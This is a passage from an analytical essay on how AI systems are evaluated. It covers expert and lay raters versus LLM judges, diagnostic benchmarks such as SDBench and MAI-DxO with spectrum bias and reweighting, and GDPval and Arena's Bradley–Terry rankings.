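Even a reliable difference might not be due to expertise. The deep-expert setting also had new questions, an additional evaluator and one different system. Hwang and colleagues could not get access to a research assistant called Elicit, so they used another, Falcon, instead. This substitution probably raised the LLM judge's agreement with people, because Elicit's reports had caused many of their disagreements. Leaving those reports out of the random setting raised agreement from 51.6% to 58.9%. The substitution does not explain the fall in agreement unless Falcon's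 reports caused even more disagreement.

The new questions are a more serious problem. Questions from someone's own research may be more specialised than those in the benchmark, which came from ordinary users, and reports on them may be harder for anyone to judge. Because the evaluators and the questions changed together, the data cannot separate their effects. The difference in expertise may also have been small, since the near-experts got priority for questions they had marked as within their expertise.

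A crossed design, in which people also judge reports on each other's questions, would separate the effects. Suppose Ana and Ben each write a set of questions, then both judge the same reports on the two sets. These invented figures show how often each of them agrees with an LLM judge.

| Evaluator (invented data) | Ana's questions | Ben's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% |
| Ben | 60% | 70% |

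Agreement averages (50 + 70) / 2 = 60% when people judge reports on their own questions and (80 + 60) / 2 = 70% when they judge reports on each other's, so deep knowledge lowers agreement by 10 points. Each person and each set of questions appears once in each average, so general differences between Ana and Ben, or between their questions, cancel out. Ana's row alone would give a fall of 30 points, but much of that is because her questions are harder to agree on.

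Ana also knows what she meant by her questions, which is a different advantage from knowing the subject. To separate the two, the organisers could add someone who works on Ana's topic but did not write the questions, and ask everyone how familiar they are with each question. *Deep Academic Survey* has part of this design, since all three of its evaluators judged every topic, making 72 comparisons between systems. But it did not recruit a specialist for each topic, so it cannot show what deep knowledge adds.

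A larger sample would be affordable. Detecting a true difference of 7.7 points with 80% probability would take about 630 independent comparisons per group. At 90 minutes for three comparisons and the study's average pay of $31 an hour, each group would take about 315 hours and cost just under $10,000. A crossed design could need fewer comparisons, because differences between people and between questions would no longer add noise.

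### How often experts agree with each other

In the random setting, two evaluators of the same reports agreed on 55% of pairs, counting a tie from one and a winner from the other as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving such pairs half credit raises the figure to 82.9%. That cannot be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. If they gave these pairs full credit instead, the evaluators chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs, and in most of their disagreements one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

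Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only comparisons between one of the best systems and the worst, the evaluators agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and with the LLM judge on 83.7%. For the two best systems, they agreed with each other on 55.3% and with the LLM judge on 43.4%. An LLM judge can therefore seem reliable when tested on mismatched systems but do poorly at comparing two good ones, which is the comparison a buyer is most likely to need.

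The evaluators also gave different weight to the same qualities. One person's medals most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a similar pattern among LLM judges and in a small study of people. Nineteen LLM judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. Yet all 19 judged the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight judged the first more insightful.

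Agreement can be much higher when the questions are narrow. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators decided whether reports met individual items on a scoring guide fully, partly or not at all. Their kappa was 0.841 over 3,695 decisions. But they were not allowed to fill gaps in a report from their own knowledge, so most of the expertise had to come from whoever wrote the guide.

### What experts put into the criteria

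In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the criteria that experts and lay users write. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, and the lay users were ten people who had previously received nutrition advice or help with learning. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one asking for a verdict on a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

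For the cereal, one dietitian wanted the recommended products to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. An answer could meet all of the lay user's criteria and still recommend a cereal the dietitian would reject. For a request about losing weight, another dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay user asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar.

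The average number of criteria on four subjects shows where the groups differed and how the dietitians' priorities changed after they saw some answers.

| Nutrition criteria about | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking the client follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
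| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Lay users wrote no criteria about the safety of diets. They included clarity and formatting from the start, whereas the dietitians added these only after reading some answers. In mathematics, lay users wrote no criteria about correct mathematical language or concepts, but they shared some of the teachers' ideas about teaching. For example, one teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, and one lay user wanted the answer to leave the student to finish the problem.

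With only five people in each group, the exact averages mean little. The study also did not test whether using the experts' criteria leads to better verdicts, and a precise criterion may reflect one dietitian's opinion instead of the profession's.

Experts do not always prefer criteria written by people. Hwang and colleagues' evaluators compared three scoring guides for the same questions. A guide written by people won 28% of its comparisons, while one that a language model compiled from points in many reports won 70%. The evaluators were asked to value coverage, which favours a list drawn from many sources. Compiling a long list of relevant points may also take less expertise than knowing which omission would be dangerous.

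### Length, references and headings

Evaluators who cannot check the substance of an answer have to judge it by other features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics in communication and technology judged answers from four chatbots on subjects ranging from the Olympics to Portuguese bus travel. They tended to reward long answers and many references, whether or not these were relevant. One evaluator marked down an answer as "too brief", although the researchers considered it clear and complete.

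Some of the questions were designed to mislead, including one about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents, and none of the evaluators reported the problem. Another question asked about an invented summit in Brussels. Gemini described the summit's outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. Someone who only counted the references or checked that they were real would find nothing wrong with that answer.

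Oliveira and colleagues did not vary length while keeping the content the same, and had no subject specialists judge the same answers. Their results therefore show that these three people relied on surface cues, but not how much subject knowledge would have helped. Such knowledge may not fully protect against these cues. *SurveyLens* (2026) had experts compare long literature surveys, and their pattern of choices suggested that section titles and headings partly influenced how they judged content. Hwang and colleagues put all their reports into one format to reduce this influence, though they suspect that the change made Elicit's reports look worse.

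LLM judges can be misled in the same way. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three models score an investor pitch for a company offering private tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, with praise for its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the models first had to write down what they knew about the subject, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

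Across 100 writing tasks, this extra step made the models agree less overall, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that the models' earlier agreement was superficial. But each model also wrote its own scoring guide after this step, and different guides would reduce agreement even if the original verdicts had been sound. Agreement rose for educational and academic writing and fell for literature, which is more persuasive evidence because different guides alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

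### Whom an LLM judge stands in for

Much of the evidence that LLM judges resemble laypeople more than specialists comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in their field. Ten lay users per field compared the same answers, as did GPT-4, the LLM judge.

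| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a specialist, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |

The written explanations suggest why GPT-4 and the specialists differed. GPT-4 often missed advice that specialists considered harmful, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient. However, the gap may be less reliable than it looks, because each agreement rate seems to be based on only 25 questions (all of GPT-4's rates are multiples of 4%). If so, GPT-4 matched lay users on only four or five more questions than it matched specialists, and telling it to act as a specialist added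 one match.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on JUDGE-BENCH, a much larger collection of human judgements that combines 20 datasets. On graded ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. But the two groups mostly rated different material, such as the plausibility of a reply in a telephone conversation for non-experts and the quality of a translation for experts, so evaluator and case are confounded here too. On one set of 350 conversations that both groups labelled for safety, GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each group, with a kappa of −0.20 for experts and −0.22 for crowd workers.

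Newer results give less support to the idea that models judge like laypeople. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot replies to people in distress. One behaviour it studied was endorsement, where the reply agrees with the user's view of who or what is to blame. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. A majority of lay raters detected only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had found. These models are much newer than GPT-4, but they also had definitions of specific behaviours to apply, while GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall. Either difference could explain the improvement.

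Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated, so differences in material cannot explain differences between the two groups' ratings. The experts distinguished between coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, while the crowd workers rated all four almost interchangeably. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed moderately with the experts on every criterion except fluency, where both the models and the crowd workers disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity predicted the experts' fluency ratings fairly well, which shows that the models contained information about fluency that their scores did not reflect.

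The strongest recent LLM judges agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between the experts, though it did less well at judging whether an idea was sound. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, had a correlation of 0.43. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate training compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. The LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

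A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. If 70% of experts prefer one report in each pair, two experts chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with 70% of them. The judge only has to predict the majority, including any mistakes that most experts make. The experts in *The Alien Space of Science* also qualified through general training in computer science or AI, so they are closer to near-experts. Hwang and colleagues tried newer judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only in the random setting. Whether the latest models can match people who know the exact question remains largely untested.

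High agreement can also hide a difference between kinds of case. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had language models write legal propositions (short statements of what the law is) from ten rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, five well established and five recent. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a PhD in law rated 100 propositions on a scale from 1 to 3. Propositions from established rulings averaged 2.66 and those from recent rulings 2.35. The propositions from recent rulings were wordier and referred more often to particular legal sources, but were about as faithful to the rulings as the others.

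The propositions were weaker for recent rulings than for established ones, but GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, found no significant difference. Its overall agreement with the two expert annotators was still 0.91 and 0.93 on a chance-corrected measure, almost as high as the 0.94 between the annotators. Most propositions received high marks, so a model could agree with the annotators on nearly all of them and still miss the difference. Two other models gave every proposition full marks.

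However, the comparison is small, and GPT-OSS wrote half of the propositions it judged. For their significance test, Xu and colleagues also treated the ratings as independent, although they all came from ten rulings. One or two unusually awkward recent rulings could account for much of the gap.

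## Medical diagnosis on published puzzles and on ordinary emergencies

A diagnosis is easier to mark than a research report because, once a hospital has established what was wrong with a patient, an evaluator only has to compare each answer with the hospital's. The result therefore depends less on who does the marking and more on which patients are in the test and, when developers report that a system beat doctors, on which doctors took part.

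### How a case becomes a published puzzle

*The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series based on a teaching exercise called a clinicopathological conference. The hospital picks a past patient whose illness it has identified, often through a biopsy or another decisive test. A doctor who does not know the diagnosis reasons through the evidence in front of colleagues, and then a pathologist or another specialist reveals it.

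Few patients' cases could appear in the series. The doctors must have reached a firm diagnosis, which excludes illnesses that nobody could explain. The case must also be instructive, which favours rare diseases and common ones that resemble other diseases. The writers already know the diagnosis, so they can leave out findings that led nowhere and include whatever a reader needs to solve the case.

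The series is also attractive for testing diagnostic machines because each case has a definite answer and plenty of evidence, but is hard enough that a good doctor can get it wrong. In 1982 the developers of INTERNIST-I, an early diagnostic program, tested it on 19 of these cases. It did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases at the conferences.

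Researchers had another reason to use the series once language models began to get nearly everything right on multiple-choice medical exams. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, objecting that such exams are unlike practice: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

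### How MAI-DxO works through a case

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive test called SDBench. The cases were consecutive in order of publication, from 2017 to 2025, but the patients were a highly selected group.

A participant, who can be a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics have not helped. The participant can then do one of three things:

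- ask about the patient's history or physical examination
- order a specific test
- commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the findings that each question or test would have produced. It refuses vague requests, such as "blood work". If the published case does not mention a test, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potential problems, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

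Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

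One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel, also using o3, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

| Participant (2025 results) | Correct diagnoses | Average estimated cost per case |
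|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from o3. The panel added at most seven percentage points, and its main benefit was lower cost. The same was broadly true of the version published in *Science* in October 2026, which worked best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), stronger underlying models accounted for much of the improvement. The headline result therefore largely compares doctors with a recent language model.

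The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the systems attempted all 304. The systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so this difference did not inflate their lead. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

### Who graded the answers

The 21 physicians were the comparison group. They made diagnoses, as MAI-DxO did, but did not judge its answers. An LLM judge, also o3, compared each diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5 using a guide written by physicians. A score of 4 means the core disease is right and the patient's care would be largely the same. A 3 means the answer is in the right general category but has an error that would change the tests or the outlook. Only scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

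Microsoft's own physicians checked the judge on 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. There were only five disagreements in total, but kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. The lower figure is probably another example of the kappa paradox, because nearly all of MAI-DxO's diagnoses were correct.

A judge built on o3 might favour a system built on o3. Physicians who checked the judge found little sign of this. In four of the five disagreements, they thought it had been too strict. The doctors and the patients are larger sources of uncertainty about the result.

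### Which doctors?

The 21 physicians worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The physicians had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best physician got 41% right.

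The 2026 paper removed the physicians' most obvious disadvantage by letting them use textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians got 36% of the journal's cases right with these materials and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO got 83%. Its lead was therefore 47 points, down from almost 66 in the 2025 results. Reference materials account for 14 of the 19 points of that drop, and small changes in the system's score and the unaided physicians' score account for the rest.

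The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone on problems that usually end up with specialists. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist rather than work out the exact type. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether the system should be compared with an individual doctor or a hospital team.

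The right baseline depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. In a remote clinic with one generalist and an internet connection, 36% may be a reasonable baseline for cases like these. It is too low for a teaching hospital, where several specialists would see the patient. The hospital's record on the published cases would be too high a baseline, because the series includes only patients who were diagnosed.

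Recruiting specialists would bring a different problem, because sending a case to a blood specialist suggests that the patient has a blood disease, which is a large part of the answer. A fairer test might let a generalist start each case and choose which specialist to consult, with the cost of the consultation included. This would take longer and cost more, but it would be closer to how hospitals solve such cases.

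### Reweighting the results for an ordinary hospital

The 2026 version of SDBench added emergency cases that were more typical, drawn from the MIMIC-IV-ED database. The database covers about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*).

| Cases (2026 results) | MAI-DxO | Physicians | MAI-DxO's lead |
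|---|---|---|---|
| Journal puzzles | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians is 14 points smaller on the emergency cases than on the published puzzles. This is mostly because the physicians did 11 points better on the emergency cases, though MAI-DxO also did slightly worse. The puzzles were harder for the physicians but apparently not for the system, perhaps because a published puzzle contains the evidence needed to solve it and an ordinary hospital record may not.

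Neither lead applies directly to a hospital that sees both kinds of patient. If *p* is the share of puzzles among its patients, the expected lead is a weighted average:

lead = 47*p* + 33(1 − *p*) = 33 + 14*p*

If 5% of the cases were puzzles, the system would get 80.15% of diagnoses right and the physicians 46.45%, a lead of 33 + 14 × 0.05 = 33.7 points. An equal mix would give a lead of 40 points. The lead is between 33 and 47 points for every possible mix, so changing the proportions cannot reverse the ranking, unlike in the invented example of systems A and B, where it did so for the experts.

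This calculation, called reweighting, treats every case as either a puzzle or an emergency, and assumes that the hospital's cases of each kind resemble those in the test. A finer division would require rating each case's complexity. The calculation also assumes that the system and the doctors would do as well on each kind of case as they did in the simulation, although real doctors can see and examine their patients. The physicians' scores of 36% and 47% must reflect similar skill and access to references for the difference to be due to the cases alone. Finally, the calculation ignores sampling error and weighs all mistakes equally, so missing a heart attack counts the same as missing a sinus infection.

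The assumption that there are only two kinds of patient could matter most. Suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients have nothing seriously wrong, and that doctors recognise this 95% of the time and the system 85% of the time. These figures are invented. If another 5% are puzzles and the remaining 55% are like the emergency cases, the lead becomes:

0.05 × 47 + 0.55 × 33 + 0.40 × (−10) = 16.5 points

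That is half the original estimate, even though the results on puzzles and emergencies have not changed.

### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call the general problem spectrum bias. This error arises when the patients used to evaluate a diagnostic test differ from those on whom doctors will use it, for example in how advanced their disease is or what other illnesses they have. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to it in 1978.

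Suppose a blood test detects 90% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the cancers are advanced, it will detect 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of them. In a screening clinic where 20% of the cancers are advanced, the same test will detect 58%. The false alarm rate also depends on which people without cancer are tested. A test that rarely raises a false alarm in healthy volunteers may often do so in patients with an inflamed bowel.

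The journal's cases are an extreme selection because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that always suspected a rare disease would lose little accuracy on them, but in an emergency department it could send people with indigestion for biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in people who do not have it.

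Reweighting can correct the proportions of patients in a test, but it cannot supply results for kinds of patient the test left out. The emergency cases fill some of the gap. But the benchmark's website (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *SDBench*) describes them as closer in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals write mainly for people they have admitted. If so, patients who went home after a few hours may be under-represented.

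Spectrum bias often makes a test look more accurate than it will be in practice. With MAI-DxO, choosing unusual cases seems to have lowered the doctors' score more than it raised the system's. A hospital comparing the two sets of cases would find almost no difference in the system's accuracy but a substantial difference in its lead over doctors.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

In a paper published in *Science* in April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues used records from 76 real emergency patients, also at Beth Israel Deaconess. OpenAI's o1, since superseded, and two experienced physicians worked from the same electronic records. They made diagnoses at three points between triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care, and admission to the hospital. People on the research team graded the diagnoses.

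At triage, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of the patients (51), compared with 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians. Its nine-patient lead over the better physician could be chance. Treating their answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the lead of about −4 to 27 percentage points. The true interval is probably narrower, because o1 and the physician diagnosed the same patients.

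Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* describes one patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model identified a history of lupus, an immune disorder that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that lupus explained the decline. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, was impressed that the model could work with the emergency department's messy records, but doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

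These patients were much closer to ordinary practice than the journal's cases, but they were not a full cross-section. The last diagnosis came at admission, which suggests that the sample left out patients the doctors sent home. The physicians worked from text alone, so they could not look at a patient, listen to their breathing or ask another question. Two people are also a very small sample of emergency doctors. Radiology researchers have methods for sampling readers as well as cases.

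The model's lead of 12 to 17 points is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 33, although physicians scored similarly in the two studies. Newer models probably explain some of the difference. But participants in SDBench could ask questions and order tests, while those in Brodeur's study had only what was in the record at the time, so the difference is not a measure of AI progress. Both results also come from the same hospital, so they provide little evidence about whether the lead would hold somewhere with different patients or less thorough records.

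### A common disease and a rare one

Case selection also affects comparisons between AI systems. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare immune disorder that attacks cartilage. Each model read the patient's history and listed three possible diseases in order of likelihood. It then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis. Two researchers graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed closely (kappa = 0.95).

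Each initial list earned 1 point if the right disease came first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and nothing otherwise. For COPD, the models' average scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 and did not differ significantly. For relapsing polychondritis, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.39, and the differences were highly significant. Someone who tested the models only on COPD would have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered.

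Test results also helped much more with the rare disease than with COPD. DeepSeek-V3 put the rare disease first in 9 of the 28 cases after reading the history, and diagnosed it in 20 once it had all the results. Doubao 1.5 improved from 10 cases to 22. Accuracy on COPD was between 82% and 93% at every stage. A test that supplies all the evidence at once would therefore hide much of what makes the rare disease difficult to diagnose, which is a good argument for an interactive format like SDBench's.

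But rarity may not be the cause. Relapsing polychondritis can affect several organs, so its cases are more complex as well as rarer, and comparing one rare disease with one common one cannot separate the effects of rarity and complexity. Wang and colleagues also excluded patients whose other illnesses might confuse the diagnosis. Many people with COPD also have heart disease, which can cause the same breathlessness, so COPD was probably easier to recognise in the study than in a clinic.

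### Hard cases or consecutive patients

The best argument for using hard cases is that easy ones cannot distinguish between strong systems. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models, all now old, on 60 common cases and 104 complex ones. Once the models had basic test results for the common cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got every diagnosis right and several others were close behind. No later model could have improved on that score. On the complex cases, the best score was 42% from the history and examination alone and 83% with advanced tests, which left room for improvement.

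The complex cases were difficult, but there were too few of them to rank the leading models reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3%, which was not significantly better than the 77.5% scored by GPT-4, a model about two years older. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 730 cases per model if the results were independent, though fewer if both models attempted the same cases. The journal publishes about 36 cases a year, judging by the number in SDBench, so a test made only of its newest cases will always be small.

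Hard cases also matter because a doctor is more likely to want help with a disease they have never seen than with a chest infection, and a missed rare disease can leave a patient without treatment for years. If a hospital plans to use a system only for second opinions on patients its doctors can't diagnose, the journal's puzzles resemble those patients more closely than a random sample of emergencies would.

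For most other uses, a better test is a set of consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible who arrives during a given period. Because nobody selects them for being interesting, they include people with vague symptoms, several illnesses at once or nothing much wrong, in the proportions the hospital will face. Evaluating the system on them reveals false alarms and unnecessary tests as well as missed diagnoses. A random sample of patients has the same advantages.

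Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. According to the Express Tribune, the study will test triage in the emergency waiting room, which is a different task from naming a rare disease. A patient with chest pain needs someone to decide quickly how urgent the case is, and the exact diagnosis can often wait.

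Samples of consecutive patients include few rare diseases. If one patient in 100 is a puzzle, a sample of 76 has a 0.99⁷⁶ = 47% chance of containing none, and finding 50 puzzles would take about 5,000 patients. It takes less work to collect the puzzles on their own, publish separate results for each set, and let each hospital weight them to match its own patients. But the hospital still needs a sample of its own consecutive patients to estimate the proportions and to check whether it sees a kind of patient that neither set includes.

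## Professional tasks and public votes

A hospital can test a diagnostic system on the patients who arrive in a given week. Most other work does not supply a stream of cases with known answers, so people have to write the cases and judge the results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals write tasks from their own jobs, and other people in the same occupation compare the results. In Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a question and vote on the answers.

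### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, about five per sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. This produced 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses, software developers and audio-video technicians.

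The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants got to contribute. Each wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Reviewers then checked that the task was typical of the occupation and that a colleague could complete it from the information given. The published comparisons use 220 of the full set of 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. The median task in this subset would take a professional five hours.

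Patwardhan and colleagues excluded much professional work, including manual work and anything that depended on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Three-quarters of the 220 tasks take ten hours or less. The model answers each request once and cannot ask what the client meant. Reviewers rated 89% of the requests as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Its win rate, like those of some other models, also fell steadily as tasks got longer. Both results suggest that the exclusions made the models look better than they would across a whole job.

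### What 71% agreement means

The graders saw the request, the attached files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. A grader's first judgement of a task took 109 minutes on average. A grader comparing two financial models has to understand the brief, look through the source files and check the calculations in both, whereas a chatbot's answer may take a minute to read.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the models in the original paper, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals' work. Because OpenAI's own test put a competitor's model first, favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the result. According to the graders, Claude did best on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 did best on following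 instructions and calculating correctly, so a client who cares only about the numbers might rank GPT-5 above Claude.

These scores have since risen a long way. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons.

Two professionals judging the same pair agreed 70.8% of the time, with a win against a loss scored as no agreement and a tie against either one scored as half. A grader who called everything a tie would score at least 50%, so 70.8% is less impressive than it sounds.

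A simplified calculation shows what this does to differences between models. Suppose there are no ties, and every grader has the same chance *q* of choosing the product that most of the profession would prefer. Two graders agree if both choose it or both miss it:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, so *q* ≈ 0.82

Suppose most of the profession would prefer model A's work to the human's on 55% of tasks, and model B's on 45%. If a grader agrees with the majority 82% of the time, A's expected win rate is 0.82 × 55 + 0.18 × 45 = 53.2%, and B's is 46.8%. Disagreement between graders reduces the gap between the models from 10 points to 6.4.

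More graders make the win rates more precise but do not restore the missing four points. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, from three attempts with three graders each, but used only 220 tasks. On the same assumptions, and treating the two models' results as independent, their win rates would have to differ by roughly four to seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For a single occupation, with five tasks, the difference would have to be about 28 to 43 points, so the published set is too small to rank similar models within any one occupation.

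The calculation treats minority verdicts as errors, which may be unfair because two accountants can want different things from the same report, as evaluators did from the same website. When other professionals reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work better than the human's in about 23% of ratings and catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3%. A win rate counts a catastrophic failure as the same loss as a slightly dull presentation.

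### How votes become a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a free website where a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

Arena compares systems using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Simple win rates would be misleading because most pairs of systems meet on different questions, and a system that mostly faced weak opponents would look too good.

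Suppose that voters prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to model C in 75 of 100. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 75/25 = 3. If C has a strength of 1, B has a strength of 3 and A has a strength of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The statistical model predicts that A would beat C in 4.5 / 5.5 = 82% of comparisons, even though nobody has compared them.

Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a system with ten times the strength of another scores 400 points more. A is 400 × log₁₀(1.5) = 70 points above B, and B is 191 above C. If B's score is 1500, A's is 1570 and C's is 1309. For a lead of *d* points, the predicted win rate is:

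win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

When all three pairs have real votes, usually no set of strengths fits the votes perfectly, so the software finds the set that makes those votes most probable.

Bradley–Terry keeps the rating model's system term and drops both interactions. If the people who compared A with B asked about programming and those who compared B with C asked for poems, its prediction for A against C may be badly wrong.

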